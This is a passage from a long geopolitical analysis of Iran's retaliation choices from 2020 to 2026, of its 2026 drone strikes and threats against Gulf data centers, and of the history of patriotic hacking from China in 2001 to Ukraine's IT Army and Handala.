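The attack killed no Americans. Trump said that none had been harmed and that Iran appeared to be standing down, but the Pentagon later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 service members. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US forces in the region, estimated that the missiles could have killed 100 to 150 people if he had not cleared the base. The attack was more dangerous than a purely symbolic reply, because avoiding deaths depended on the Americans moving out of danger, and Iran could not be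 certain that they would.

Iran described the attack differently to different audiences. State television claimed that the missiles had killed 80 Americans, while Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told the world that Iran had "concluded" its proportionate response. The brain injuries became public gradually over the following month, and by then neither government wanted to resume fighting. Militias allied with Iran, however, kept firing rockets at American troops in Iraq and killed two of them in March.

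A few hours after the missile launch, the Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, apparently mistaking it for an American missile. All 176 people aboard died, many of them Iranian. The government denied responsibility for three days. When it admitted the truth, days after Soleimani's funeral, protesters angry about the airliner and the lies gathered in Tehran and other cities and demanded that Khamenei go. No comparable protest demanded a harder blow against the United States, so the government faced more danger in the streets from its own conduct than from sparing American lives.

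### Notice before Al Udeid

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 by bombing three nuclear sites, including Natanz. Iran had been firing at Israeli cities throughout the conflict, but it responded more cautiously to the United States, launching 14 missiles on June 23 at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region.

Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving "early notice". Press reports at the time said the warning had reached Washington through diplomatic channels hours before the attack. Qatar closed its airspace before the missiles arrived, and the United States had already moved most of its aircraft away. Qatari officials later denied that they had agreed to the attack for show. Air defenses stopped nearly all the missiles, but one damaged a communications dome.

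At home, Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defense and foreign policy, said Iran had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. This let the public see the response as equal, whatever damage it did. Khamenei called Iran's attack a slap in America's face. Trump called it "very weak", which gave him a reason not to retaliate.

That evening Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel that Qatar had helped arrange. Fighting stopped the next morning after a final exchange of fire. The war probably ended mainly because Israel had already hit most of what it wanted to hit, Trump did not want a longer campaign, and Iran was losing launchers every day. The mildness of the attack also let both leaders stop without losing face.

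### The first hours of the 2026 war

Protests over the economy broke out in Iran in December 2025, and by late January security forces had killed thousands of people while suppressing the protests. On February 28, in the middle of nuclear negotiations, the United States and Israel began bombing targets across the country. Israeli aircraft struck a group of senior officials at about 6:45 a.m. GMT, killing Khamenei.

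Iran's first missiles left for Israel at 9:05. The government did not confirm Khamenei's death until March 1, so public outcry over his death cannot have caused the first salvo. Iran had also prepared a decentralized defense that allowed units to keep fighting after losing their leaders. By the end of the first day, it had attacked Israel and American bases in Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It soon hit ports, hotels and data centers in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

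In 2020 and 2025 Iran's leaders had good reason to expect that a limited reply would end the matter. In 2026 their enemies were killing them, and Trump was calling on Iranians to overthrow what remained of the government. This difference affects the earlier condition for retaliation (V + D > C). Suppose that in 2020 a strike meant to kill many Americans had a military value of V = 3, domestic pressure was D = 4, and the harm from the American response would have been C = 10. Restraint was the better choice, because V + D was only 7. In 2026 Iran was being bombed whether or not it retaliated, so C covers only the extra harm that retaliation would bring. If that was 3 and closing the strait was worth 5, Iran would have retaliated even without domestic pressure.

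Retaliating did Iran considerable extra harm, since Gulf states it had attacked began striking back. But it also had military value. Fuel prices rose around the world, and the Republicans lost control of Congress in November. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who explained the defeat by saying, "The reason we lost is the war."

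Iran's leaders may also have decided that their earlier restraint had failed, because the ceasefire of June 2025 lasted only eight months. A Foreign Affairs essay of November 2026, in Minval Politika's Russian version, argues that they learned from the war to seek concessions through violence rather than dialogue. Khamenei, who had presided over both limited replies, was also no longer in power to order another.

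### A successor nobody has seen

On March 8, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had close ties to the Guards. *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (Azarmehr, 2026) reports that, by the official count, 59 of the 88 members attended and 49 voted for him. The article is a hostile commentary that doubts whether he governs at all. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that the attack of February 28 wounded Mojtaba and killed his father, wife and son. He has not appeared in public since, and communicates in writing or through deputies.

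The new supreme leader could hardly have begun his rule by forgiving the people who had killed his family, and a new leader has not yet earned the authority to persuade others to accept a compromise. But Iran had been retaliating for eight days when he took office, so the succession can explain only why it kept fighting. It is also unclear how much he decided. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures running the country. President Masoud Pezeshkian has spoken of difficulty communicating with the supreme leader, and ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* notes reports of friction between his government and the Guards.

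The Guards gained from this because they had the missiles and their rivals were weaker. In *Iran's New Grand Strategy*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2026, the scholars Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr argue that the killings brought a younger generation of commanders to power. These officers grew up under the Islamic Republic and take its right to rule for granted. Bajoghli and Nasr consider them calculating nationalists, less driven by grievance than their predecessors. The November essay reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the war strengthened those who put revolutionary resistance ahead of governing. On either account, the new leaders have little reason to regret retaliating forcefully.

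Iran has still been willing to stop fighting. It accepted a two-week ceasefire on April 8 and signed a memorandum to end the war in mid-June. When the United States attacked again later that month, the Guards said they had hit eight American installations in reprisal. Their statement appeared in *Decisive response* (2026), a report by Press TV, the state's English-language channel. The two sides agreed to resume the ceasefire on June 28, the day of that report. It collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait.

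### Did the war rally Iranians?

An Iranian under bombardment might want to defend the country without supporting its rulers. Another might want to defend the country and also support its rulers, but not want revenge. Much of the argument over the rally effect of 2026 comes from treating these three attitudes as one.

Bajoghli and Nasr point out that no uprising followed Trump's appeal. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, replies that a government can survive while relying increasingly on coercion, and that survival alone is weak evidence of its legitimacy. Mina's argument is stronger, because people who had watched security forces kill thousands of protesters in January had good reason to stay indoors in March, whatever they thought of the government.

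There is still good evidence that the bombing changed some minds. Al Jazeera's Arabic site interviewed people in Tehran about three weeks into the war. A 67-year-old shopkeeper said that he used to criticize the authorities day and night, but that people unite when they see their homes bombed. An academic said that some of her students who had protested months earlier were now volunteering for civil defense and street checkpoints. Interviews in a wartime police state can't show how common such changes were.

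The polls disagree wildly:

| Survey | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Qom University, March | 92 percent rejected any truce |
| Surveys cited by the Fars news agency, March | 81 percent thought hitting American bases was right |
| Unnamed academic polls cited on state television, April | 87 percent wanted to continue the war |
| GAMAAN, June | 42 percent called the American and Israeli attacks aggression, 40 percent a humanitarian intervention |

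The first three come from institutions or media close to the state. Al Jazeera warned that official media were almost the only source on public opinion while the internet was cut off. State television gave no method or sample size for its figure, and Iranians ridiculed it, according to Iran International's *Iran nearing ‘breaking point’ under military and economic pressure, Cruz says* (2026).

*Over half of Iranians view Netanyahu positively* (Greyman-Kennard, 2026) reports on a survey of 31,450 people inside Iran by GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands. In the survey, 60 percent were satisfied that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic, and only 24 percent were saddened by Khamenei's death. At least 18 percent called the attacks aggression but were not saddened by his death.

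The survey probably overstates hostility to the government. It reached people through three tools for getting around censorship (Cohen, *Am­id war and persecution, Iranians remain hungry for change*), which government supporters need less, and a quarter of the respondents said they had joined the winter's protests. But *Up to one-fifth of Iranians still support hardline rulers despite war* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) gives a figure for the government's base similar to the survey's. Even the hard-line Kayhan, which claims in *War Cemented Iran’s National Unity* that the attack strengthened solidarity, concedes that support for Iran in wartime should not be read as approval of all domestic policies.

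The war seems to have rallied some Iranians around their country but to have won little lasting support for its rulers. The government behaves as though it doubts its popularity. Reuters' *Iran's rulers survived the war* (2026) describes harsh punishments for dissent and near-constant official rallies throughout the fighting. On November 23 the authorities gave a singer 74 lashes for a concert she had streamed without a headscarf two years earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition.

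### Who wanted revenge

The figure of 92 percent of Iranians rejecting a truce in March was probably either wrong or based on answers people gave because they seemed safe. Iran's leaders accepted a truce less than three weeks later and no revolt followed, which would be surprising if nearly the whole country had opposed it.

In June, Reuters spoke to four serving Iranian officials and one former official. Hard-liners wanted revenge and new weapons, while the public wanted relief from poverty. All four serving officials acknowledged or hinted that protests could resume if living standards did not improve. The former official, a reformist, said this danger was one reason Iran had agreed to reopen the strait. His politics may have biased his account, but it suggests that D had two opposing parts. Leaders risked angering hard-liners if they stopped fighting and everyone waiting for the economy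 to recover if they continued.

The hard-liners could press their case from inside the government. By August rival leaders were arguing openly, and Infobae's *Los líderes de Irán muestran un frente unido* (2026) called their dispute a struggle over the country's future. That month Mojtaba Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) argues that leaders formed by the Iran-Iraq War will fight back before giving in. The November essay in Foreign Affairs says they still intend to avenge Ali Khamenei.

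By late autumn the fighting had shrunk to clashes around the strait, but the United States had been blockading Iran's ports again since July. On November 21 the Guards claimed to have hit their 58th American MQ-9 drone, according to Tehran Times' *‘Iran to determine the battlefield’*. In 2019, the loss of a single drone had nearly led to American airstrikes. Calls to break the blockade were growing in Tehran, and Trump threatened to sink any tankers that tried to break it. CBS News reported that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive.

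On November 30 Rezaei appeared on CNN in his Guards uniform and said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, including an end to the blockade. He also threatened American bases in Europe and data centers in the Gulf if the war resumed. Meanwhile, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was offering to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met Iran's terms. The navy's commander promised new measures against the blockade "soon", but National Herald's *Iran’s navy chief signals action against US naval blockade* noted that he gave no timetable.

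## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Rezaei's threat to data centers in the Gulf was credible because Iran had already attacked some. On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three buildings owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider as large as AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

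These were commercial cloud sites, where AWS rents storage and computing power to banks, app companies and governments. Iran was not trying to stop a frontier AI project. The Modern War Institute at West Point explains that training a large AI model can take more than 100,000 graphics chips packed closely together, while ordinary cloud sites run on conventional processors. The attacks are still the closest precedent for a publicly known physical attack on American-owned computing.

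### Which sites Iran hit and which it claimed

AWS said on its public status page that drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a drone exploding nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones or missiles struck all three. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* also reports direct hits on the two UAE sites but attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. AWS's account is the most reliable because the company could inspect the buildings and had no obvious reason to invent a near miss.

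The Iranian news agency Fars, however, said the Bahrain site had been a deliberate target, "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to Tom's Hardware, the Revolutionary Guards said they chose it because AWS runs US military workloads there. Iran thus made its most specific claim about the one building it apparently did not hit directly. The drone may have missed, or air defenses may have brought it down close by. The Guards may also have been aiming at something else in Bahrain, where they were attacking American forces, and taken credit for the damage afterward.

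RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites too, because Iran was striking other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and a data center is hard to miss. The military justification for the strikes is weaker. The US military uses AWS, and Kahn reports that this includes running Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the attacks disrupted any military use. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though the damaged sites might have held some contractor data. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites held any such data.

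The strikes were more likely meant to make the war expensive for Iran's enemies. The Gulf states had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, whose shares drive much of the US stock market, and an attack on the companies' data centers could frighten investors in the Gulf and the United States. RUSI leaves open whether Iran's surviving leaders or a junior commander chose the targets.

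### What the attacks cost

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep operating when one zone fails. The attacks of March 1 shut down two of the three zones in the UAE region and one zone in Bahrain. They damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Three big Emirati banks, two payments firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, reported disruptions.

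None of these accounts mentions a death at the data centers, but AWS did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether anyone had been hurt, so deaths can't be ruled out.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS announced on September 15 that it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its UAE zones. It was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Arab 48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reports that most customers in Bahrain had taken AWS's advice and moved their work elsewhere before the April failure.

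### Later attacks and the threat to Stargate

After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The Modern War Institute says that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month later, and that Iran then declared eighteen technology companies military targets.

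The Guards also claimed a later attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, days after warning that they might hit American companies in the Gulf. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain data center months after the first strikes, and that Iranian state media called it "destroyed". These may be two accounts of the same attack, which may have caused the April failure, but the reports are too vague about dates to be sure.

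In April the Guards threatened Stargate UAE, a campus planned for Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Attacking it would be closer to attacking an AI project than anything Iran did in March. But Iran seems to have threatened it, like Oracle and IBM, because it was valuable American property within range, rather than to stop OpenAI from building a particular model. OpenAI was expected to take one of the campus's five gigawatts of capacity but had not signed a lease by September.

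### One item in a larger war

No government is known to have presented a strike as retaliation for the attack on the data centers. The United States had been bombing Iran since the day before the attack, so it had no separate decision to make about retaliating. Some Gulf states eventually struck Iran, but by then Iran had also hit their ports and hotels, and nothing links the Gulf states' strikes to the attack on AWS.

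The host states mostly treated the strikes as a matter of safety and protecting property. Bahrain's Interior Ministry spoke of civil defense crews putting out a fire. The UAE began to review its plans for huge AI campuses and considered spreading them over several sites, putting them underground or making them more resistant to explosions. In the United States, Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defenses. AWS told its customers to move their data. These steps and proposals were ways to limit the damage from another attack, and none required retaliation against Iran.

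The attacks would probably have caused little American anger even in peacetime, because they happened on foreign soil, hit a private company's property and, as far as anyone has reported, killed nobody. The 2019 cases suggest that the absence of deaths matters most, since the United States launched airstrikes over the death of one contractor in Iraq but not over the far more costly attack on Saudi oil facilities.

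The people who suffered most directly from the AWS attacks, such as customers in Dubai who couldn't use a banking app, were also poorly placed to pressure Washington because they had no vote in the United States. Americans at home would hardly have noticed the outage, and any who were angry at Iran could already see the United States bombing it. The war alone is enough to explain why nobody demanded a separate response, so the attacks are a poor test of how much pressure a similar attack would create in peacetime.

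### Rezaei's threat

By October Iran was again threatening American computing in the region. Press TV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) warned that further American aggression could put data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk. Mohsen Rezaei repeated the threat to CNN at the end of November, saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (quoted in Landymore, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, 2026).

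The threat applied only if President Trump restarted the war, and it concerned sites that American companies were building in the Middle East. WSVN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*, which carries CNN's text, reports that Rezaei predicted a crisis worse than the crash of 1929 and said every American family's investments would suffer. He was appealing to American voters' concern for their savings four weeks after the Republicans had lost Congress. If enough Americans had believed him, they would have had a reason to punish Trump for attacking Iran, so the threat was an attempt to create pressure for restraint within the United States.

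Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian account of CNN's follow-up report, says that about six analysts expected serious harm to the Gulf economies if Iran kept up such attacks, but not an American collapse. The six Gulf Cooperation Council states together have roughly 115 data centers. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that the United States is likely to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. Any effect on Trump is also hard to see. He had told CNN earlier in November that a return to war was "highly unlikely" as long as negotiations progressed.

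### "Feel free to do some target practice"

On November 30 the entertainment site TMZ posted a clip of the interview on X, and users began suggesting American data centers as targets. A Texas boxing podcast asked Rezaei not to hit one near Dallas and gave its address and size. Another user posted a map of sites in Arizona and told him to "feel free to do some target practice," and others suggested that he run for office in 2028.

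The headlines presented the joke rather literally. International Business Times UK's *Americans Beg Iranian Security Chief to 'Do Some Target Practice'* describes the boxing post as "apparently sarcastic" and reports no sign of coordination with Iran. The same outlet's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* cautions that nobody has verified who the users were or even whether they were American. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers, disgruntled US residents send addresses* notes that Iran cannot reach American soil with the methods it used in the Gulf. People could joke safely because nobody expected a strike on the United States.

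### What voters and poll respondents were asked

The jokes drew on a real grievance, as many Americans dislike living near data centers, mainly because of electricity prices, water use, noise and the land they take. In Medina County, Ohio, the price of electricity in a county purchasing program rose from 6.05 to 9.50 cents per kilowatt-hour between April and May 2026, and officials named data centers as one of the causes.

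Several figures circulated with the story:

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70 percent | Gallup, March, as reported by International Business Times UK | Americans who objected to AI data centers in their own communities |
| 61 percent | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July, as reported by International Business Times UK | Adults opposed to local construction, up 12 points from earlier in the year |
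| 71 percent | Bowling Green State University, October, as reported by Newsweek | Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new construction |
| 56 percent | NBC exit poll, November, as reported by Engadget | Voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress |
| 40 of 41 | Ballotpedia's count of local measures on November 3 | Contests in which voters favored limits on data centers |

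Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. Only Harwood, North Dakota, went against this pattern, rejecting a review requirement for large projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives a total of 45 measures, but it used another tracker's count from the morning after the election, when five places had not reported any results.

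The 40 of 41 result was lopsided, but only five of the measures were complete bans, and nine of the 41 were non-binding. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that many of the others set conditions, such as a 25-megawatt limit or a 180-day pause. The measures also appeared only in places where data centers were already an issue. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Ohio alone had 21.

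HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* mentions an election-day poll with the same 56 percent figure as the exit poll, and it is probably the same survey. AI and data centers ranked last of five issues in that poll, behind issues including corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran.

Nobody in these polls or elections was asked how the United States should respond if a foreign state blew up a data center in Ohio. Someone can vote to keep a data center out of town and still be furious when another country destroys it, because residents want to decide for themselves what stands in their town. An attack might also kill workers or neighbors. In Tehran, the shopkeeper who had criticized his government day and night still wanted people to unite once bombs were falling on their homes.

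Americans have also reacted strongly to much smaller intrusions. The Chinese balloon of 2023 destroyed nothing, but most of the public supported shooting it down, and the House unanimously condemned China. People could object to a foreign balloon flying over missile fields in Montana without feeling any attachment to the fields themselves.

Rivalry with a foreign state rallies the public less than an attack by one does. *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting Data Centers* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in August Trump called data centers a "Golden Goose" for the economy and said China "could not be happier" about local opposition. Nine weeks later, voters restricted them anyway. The unpopularity of data centers might still soften the reaction to a strike that killed nobody, since fewer people would care about the loss of the building. But a president who did not respond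 would have to defend his failure to protect American soil, and opponents could criticize him for it without defending data centers.

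## Patriotic hackers who retaliate on their own

A leader who chooses restraint after an attack cannot be sure that every citizen will comply. Anyone with a computer can attack the other side's websites without the government's permission. The earlier condition for retaliation (V + D > C) assumes that the person deciding worries about the enemy's response. A student who vandalizes a foreign ministry's website has little reason to worry, because any response would fall on the whole country.

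Patriotic hackers are volunteers who attack foreign computers in their country's name, with or without state approval. They mostly deface websites, replacing the front page with their own message, or block them with a flood of traffic. Some live abroad and act for the country their families came from, as *Cyber Conflict as an Emergent Social Phenomenon* notes. Governments can be involved to very different degrees:

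| Type | Who chooses the targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent volunteers | The hackers, without government involvement | Americans who attacked Chinese sites in 2001 |
| Tolerated groups | The hackers, while their government looks on | The Honker Union of China in 2001 |
| State-directed volunteers | Officials or people working with them | The IT Army of Ukraine |
| State units posing as volunteers | The state | Handala, in the view of many researchers |

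Under international law, a state is responsible for private attacks if the attackers follow its instructions or act under its direction or control, or if it adopts the attacks as its own. The Tehran embassy seizure is the standard example of adoption. In 1980 the International Court of Justice did not attribute the students' initial assault to Iran, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it. A government that merely tolerates hackers may still breach a duty to stop people on its territory from harming other states, though lawyers disagree about how far that duty covers computer attacks.

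### The Chinese and American hackers of 2001

After the EP-3 collision of April 1, 2001, China's government kept students off the streets, but Chinese hackers protested online. Defacements of Chinese websites preceded their campaign. One hacker, apparently American, had been defacing Chinese sites since early March and did not mention politics until ten days after the collision. *Cyber Conflict* suggests that such defacements may have provoked the Chinese campaign as much as the collision did. The Honker Union, whose name comes from a Chinese term for "red hacker", declared a "responsibility to respond to the American hacker challenge", according to Government Executive's *Chinese hackers declare war on U.S. Web sites* (2001).

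In late April the US National Infrastructure Protection Center, which tracked computer threats, warned network administrators to expect attacks between April 30 and May 7. Olavsrud (2001), in *Government Warns of Possible Chinese Hacker Attacks*, reported that the period included two Chinese holidays and the anniversary of the Belgrade bombing.

The White House website was blocked or hard to reach for about six hours on May 4, though the White House never said who was responsible. Other pages displayed pictures of Wang Wei, the dead pilot. *Foundation Site Hit by Pro-China Hackers* (Wallace, 2001) reports that the MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago charity, found a Chinese flag on its front page and restored the page in less than an hour. An American coalition called Project China began defacing Chinese sites on May 1, and American hackers posted pornography and messages promoting drug use.

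Estimates of the number of sites vary widely. The National Infrastructure Protection Center's *Cyber Protests* (2001) gives the lowest estimates. Bacon's *The China Syndrome* (2001) and Vatis's *Cyber Attacks During the War on Terrorism* (2001) give higher ones. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Capability of the People's Republic of China to Conduct Cyber Warfare* reports the hackers' own claims.

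| Source | American sites | Chinese sites |
|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Protection Center | Over 100 | 300 |
| Hackers' claims, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Bacon | About 1,100 | About 1,600 |
| Vatis | About 1,200 | No figure |

The higher estimates may have drawn on the hackers' boasts. The center judged that such protests had so far done minimal damage, although some Chinese attackers broke with hacker custom by wiping servers. China's network of nationalist hackers had an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 members by then, but most knew little about hacking.

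### How Beijing reined them in

People's Daily published an online editorial calling the attacks "Web terrorism". The Honker Union ended its campaign on May 9, saying it had met its goal. RFE/RL suspected that the government had pressed the hackers to stop because it wanted to keep control of its foreign policy. That is plausible, but the hackers had announced from the start that they would stop on May 7, so they may have needed little pressure.

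China arrested nobody, and Vatis inferred that the authorities had at least tolerated the attacks. Later events support his inference. In August the state news agency Xinhua invited two nationalist hackers to answer readers' questions online, about two weeks after their group had attacked Japanese government sites over the prime minister's visit to a war shrine. In Chinascope's translation, *Red Hackers Guests on Xinhuanet*, one of them praised the government's "immense tolerance" during the May campaign and said the hackers would change their ways if they caused trouble for China's foreign relations.

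As the first anniversary of the campaign approached in 2002, the government asked hackers not to launch new attacks. Party media warned that hacking was illegal in any country, and the groups gradually stood down. In 2009 China broadened its law against hacking, which had covered only break-ins to Chinese government systems. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem* describes how leading members of the old groups founded security companies or joined large technology firms. Some of their companies have since been linked to state hacking operations.

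### Estonia and Ukraine

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of its capital, Tallinn. Ethnic Russians rioted, and for about three weeks floods of traffic disrupted the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. Posts on Russian-language forums urged readers to defend the motherland and gave them targets and simple tools. The attackers also used large networks of hijacked computers.

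Estonia's foreign minister accused the Kremlin of involvement in the attacks, but its defense minister later admitted he could not prove it. Stephen Blank of the US Army War College thought Moscow had sanctioned them. According to a psychological study cited in *Cyber Conflict*, the attacks could have spread without orders because most Russian-speaking internet users were taking part or cheering, which made joining in seem normal. Russia refused to help investigate, and Estonia convicted one person, an ethnic Russian student living there.

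Ukraine's government recruited volunteer hackers openly. On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded, Digital Minister Mykhailo Fedorov called on people to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the IT Army had a public side that gave volunteers targets and tools, and an in-house team that probably had links to Ukrainian defense and intelligence services. Estonia already had a volunteer cyber unit, but it was purely defensive.

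The IT Army attacked Russian banks, online pharmacies, food delivery services and the Moscow stock exchange. It helped knock the largest telecom operators in Russian-occupied Ukraine offline, according to CEPA's *Ukraine Volunteer IT Army Confronts Tech Legal Challenges*. In October 2022 it stopped announcing targets in advance and began using software that conceals them, Lawfare reports. Volunteers who run the software lend their computers to attacks on targets that someone else has chosen. If Ukrainian officials choose the targets, the case for holding Ukraine responsible is stronger.

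The number of subscribers is a poor measure of how many people attacked anything. An organizer told Euromaidan Press that he spent the first days removing spammers who were probably Russian. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) tracked defacements and traffic floods in the early months and interviewed some of the defacers. It concluded that predictions of an organized, skilled force of volunteer hackers had not come true. The IT Army lasted, however, and was still recruiting Ukrainians abroad in March 2025, according to Vilni Media's *Ukraine’s cyber army issues a digital call to arms for the diaspora* (2025). Russia was already bombing Ukraine and is not known to have presented any missile strike as retaliation for the IT Army's attacks.

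### Volunteers and impostors in the Iran wars

During the war of June 2025, a group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It also drained about $90 million from Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange, and made the money unusable. The group presents itself as independent, but many researchers suspect that it works for Israel, which has never confirmed a link.

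When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, hackers abroad reacted the same day. The security company Radware counted 149 claimed denial-of-service attacks against 110 organizations in 16 countries by March 2, according to The Hacker News' *149 Hacktivist DDoS Attacks Hit 110 Organizations in 16 Countries* (2026). Two groups accounted for nearly 70 percent of the activity. A pro-Palestinian Tunisian group launched the first attack, and pro-Russian hackers joined in. Iran's government would have had trouble stopping these hackers because they had never been under its control.

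Handala did far more damage. It appeared in late 2023 as a pro-Palestinian volunteer group, but Malay Mail's *Who is Handala?* (2026) quotes an Israeli security company that believes the group works for Iran's intelligence ministry. On March 11 it attacked Stryker, an American medical equipment maker. The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* reports that the attack wiped nearly 80,000 devices and that emergency crews across Maryland lost the system they used to send heart readings to hospitals. The FBI later seized two of the group's web domains.

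Tehran Times' *Handala's digital storm topples US-Israeli cyber supremacy* claims the attack hit 200,000 devices and celebrates it as revenge for a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Such praise lets Iran's rulers share the credit without admitting responsibility. Handala kept making threats for months, and in July it said it would continue to target American industrial control systems, according to Press TV's *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026).

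### Could volunteers start a war?

A government attacked by patriotic hackers may blame their home state, as Estonia did, and punish it for something its leaders never ordered. The suspicion is reasonable, because some supposed volunteers do work for states. Survey respondents also give rivals less benefit of the doubt than they give allies. A leader who wanted to stop fighting could then be attacked again because of hackers he does not control.

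Volunteers may also break into sensitive systems or attack the wrong ones. Vatis reports that pro-Pakistan hackers downloaded possibly sensitive data from India's Bhabha Atomic Research Center. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, about 60 hackers, most of them American, set out to avenge them by defacing websites linked to the Middle East. One of their victims was a company that had lost employees in the World Trade Center.

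Patriotic hackers can attack even after governments have settled a dispute. In 2001 the Honker Union began its campaign more than two weeks after China had released the EP-3's crew. Indian and Pakistani hackers continued their attacks after a cease-fire in Kashmir. The National Infrastructure Protection Center says pro-Pakistan hackers defaced more than 500 Indian sites in 2000, though Vatis counted only 133.

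No government at peace is known to have responded to volunteer hacking with military force. The United States responded to the 2001 campaign by warning administrators. In 2007, Estonia's defense minister said that NATO did not regard computer attacks as clear military action, so its promise of mutual defense would not automatically apply. NATO opened a cyber defense center in Tallinn the following year.

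Governments have used force against hackers during wars. In 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the Islamic State in Syria. In 2019, during fighting in Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. In 2026 Israel destroyed a Tehran compound that Western intelligence considered a center of Iranian hacking, though it also housed other military units. Of these targets, Hussain most resembled a volunteer, but he had joined an organization that the United States was already bombing.

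This record is reassuring partly because the damage was so small. Defaced websites gave nobody much reason to fight, so these cases don't show how a government would respond if volunteers killed people. The Stryker attack came closer to that level of harm, but the United States was already at war with Iran.

Volunteer attacks might even make restraint easier, because they let people vent their anger at little risk. Fox News' *Chinese Hackers Declare Cyber War Over* reports that the Honker Union called its campaign an "outpouring of dissatisfaction". For China's government, defaced American websites were a much safer outlet than crowds throwing rocks at an embassy. If hacking satisfied some of the people who wanted revenge, it lowered D.

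Nobody measured whether the hackers or their admirers were calmer afterward. Kalathil (2002), in *Nationalism on the Net*, thought that online nationalism might push Chinese leaders toward a more militant foreign policy than they wanted. The safety-valve argument works best for a government that can tell its hackers to stop, as China could in 2002, and is weaker for Iran in 2026 because many of the volunteers were foreigners.

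### What AI has added

AI tools could let amateurs carry out attacks that used to take a state, which would make the past record of patriotic hacking a poor guide to the future. There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 that volunteers have done this. *Direct Causation* treats AI-assisted civilian hacking as a problem for the laws of war, but the Ukrainian volunteers it describes used ready-made tools against targets that administrators had picked.

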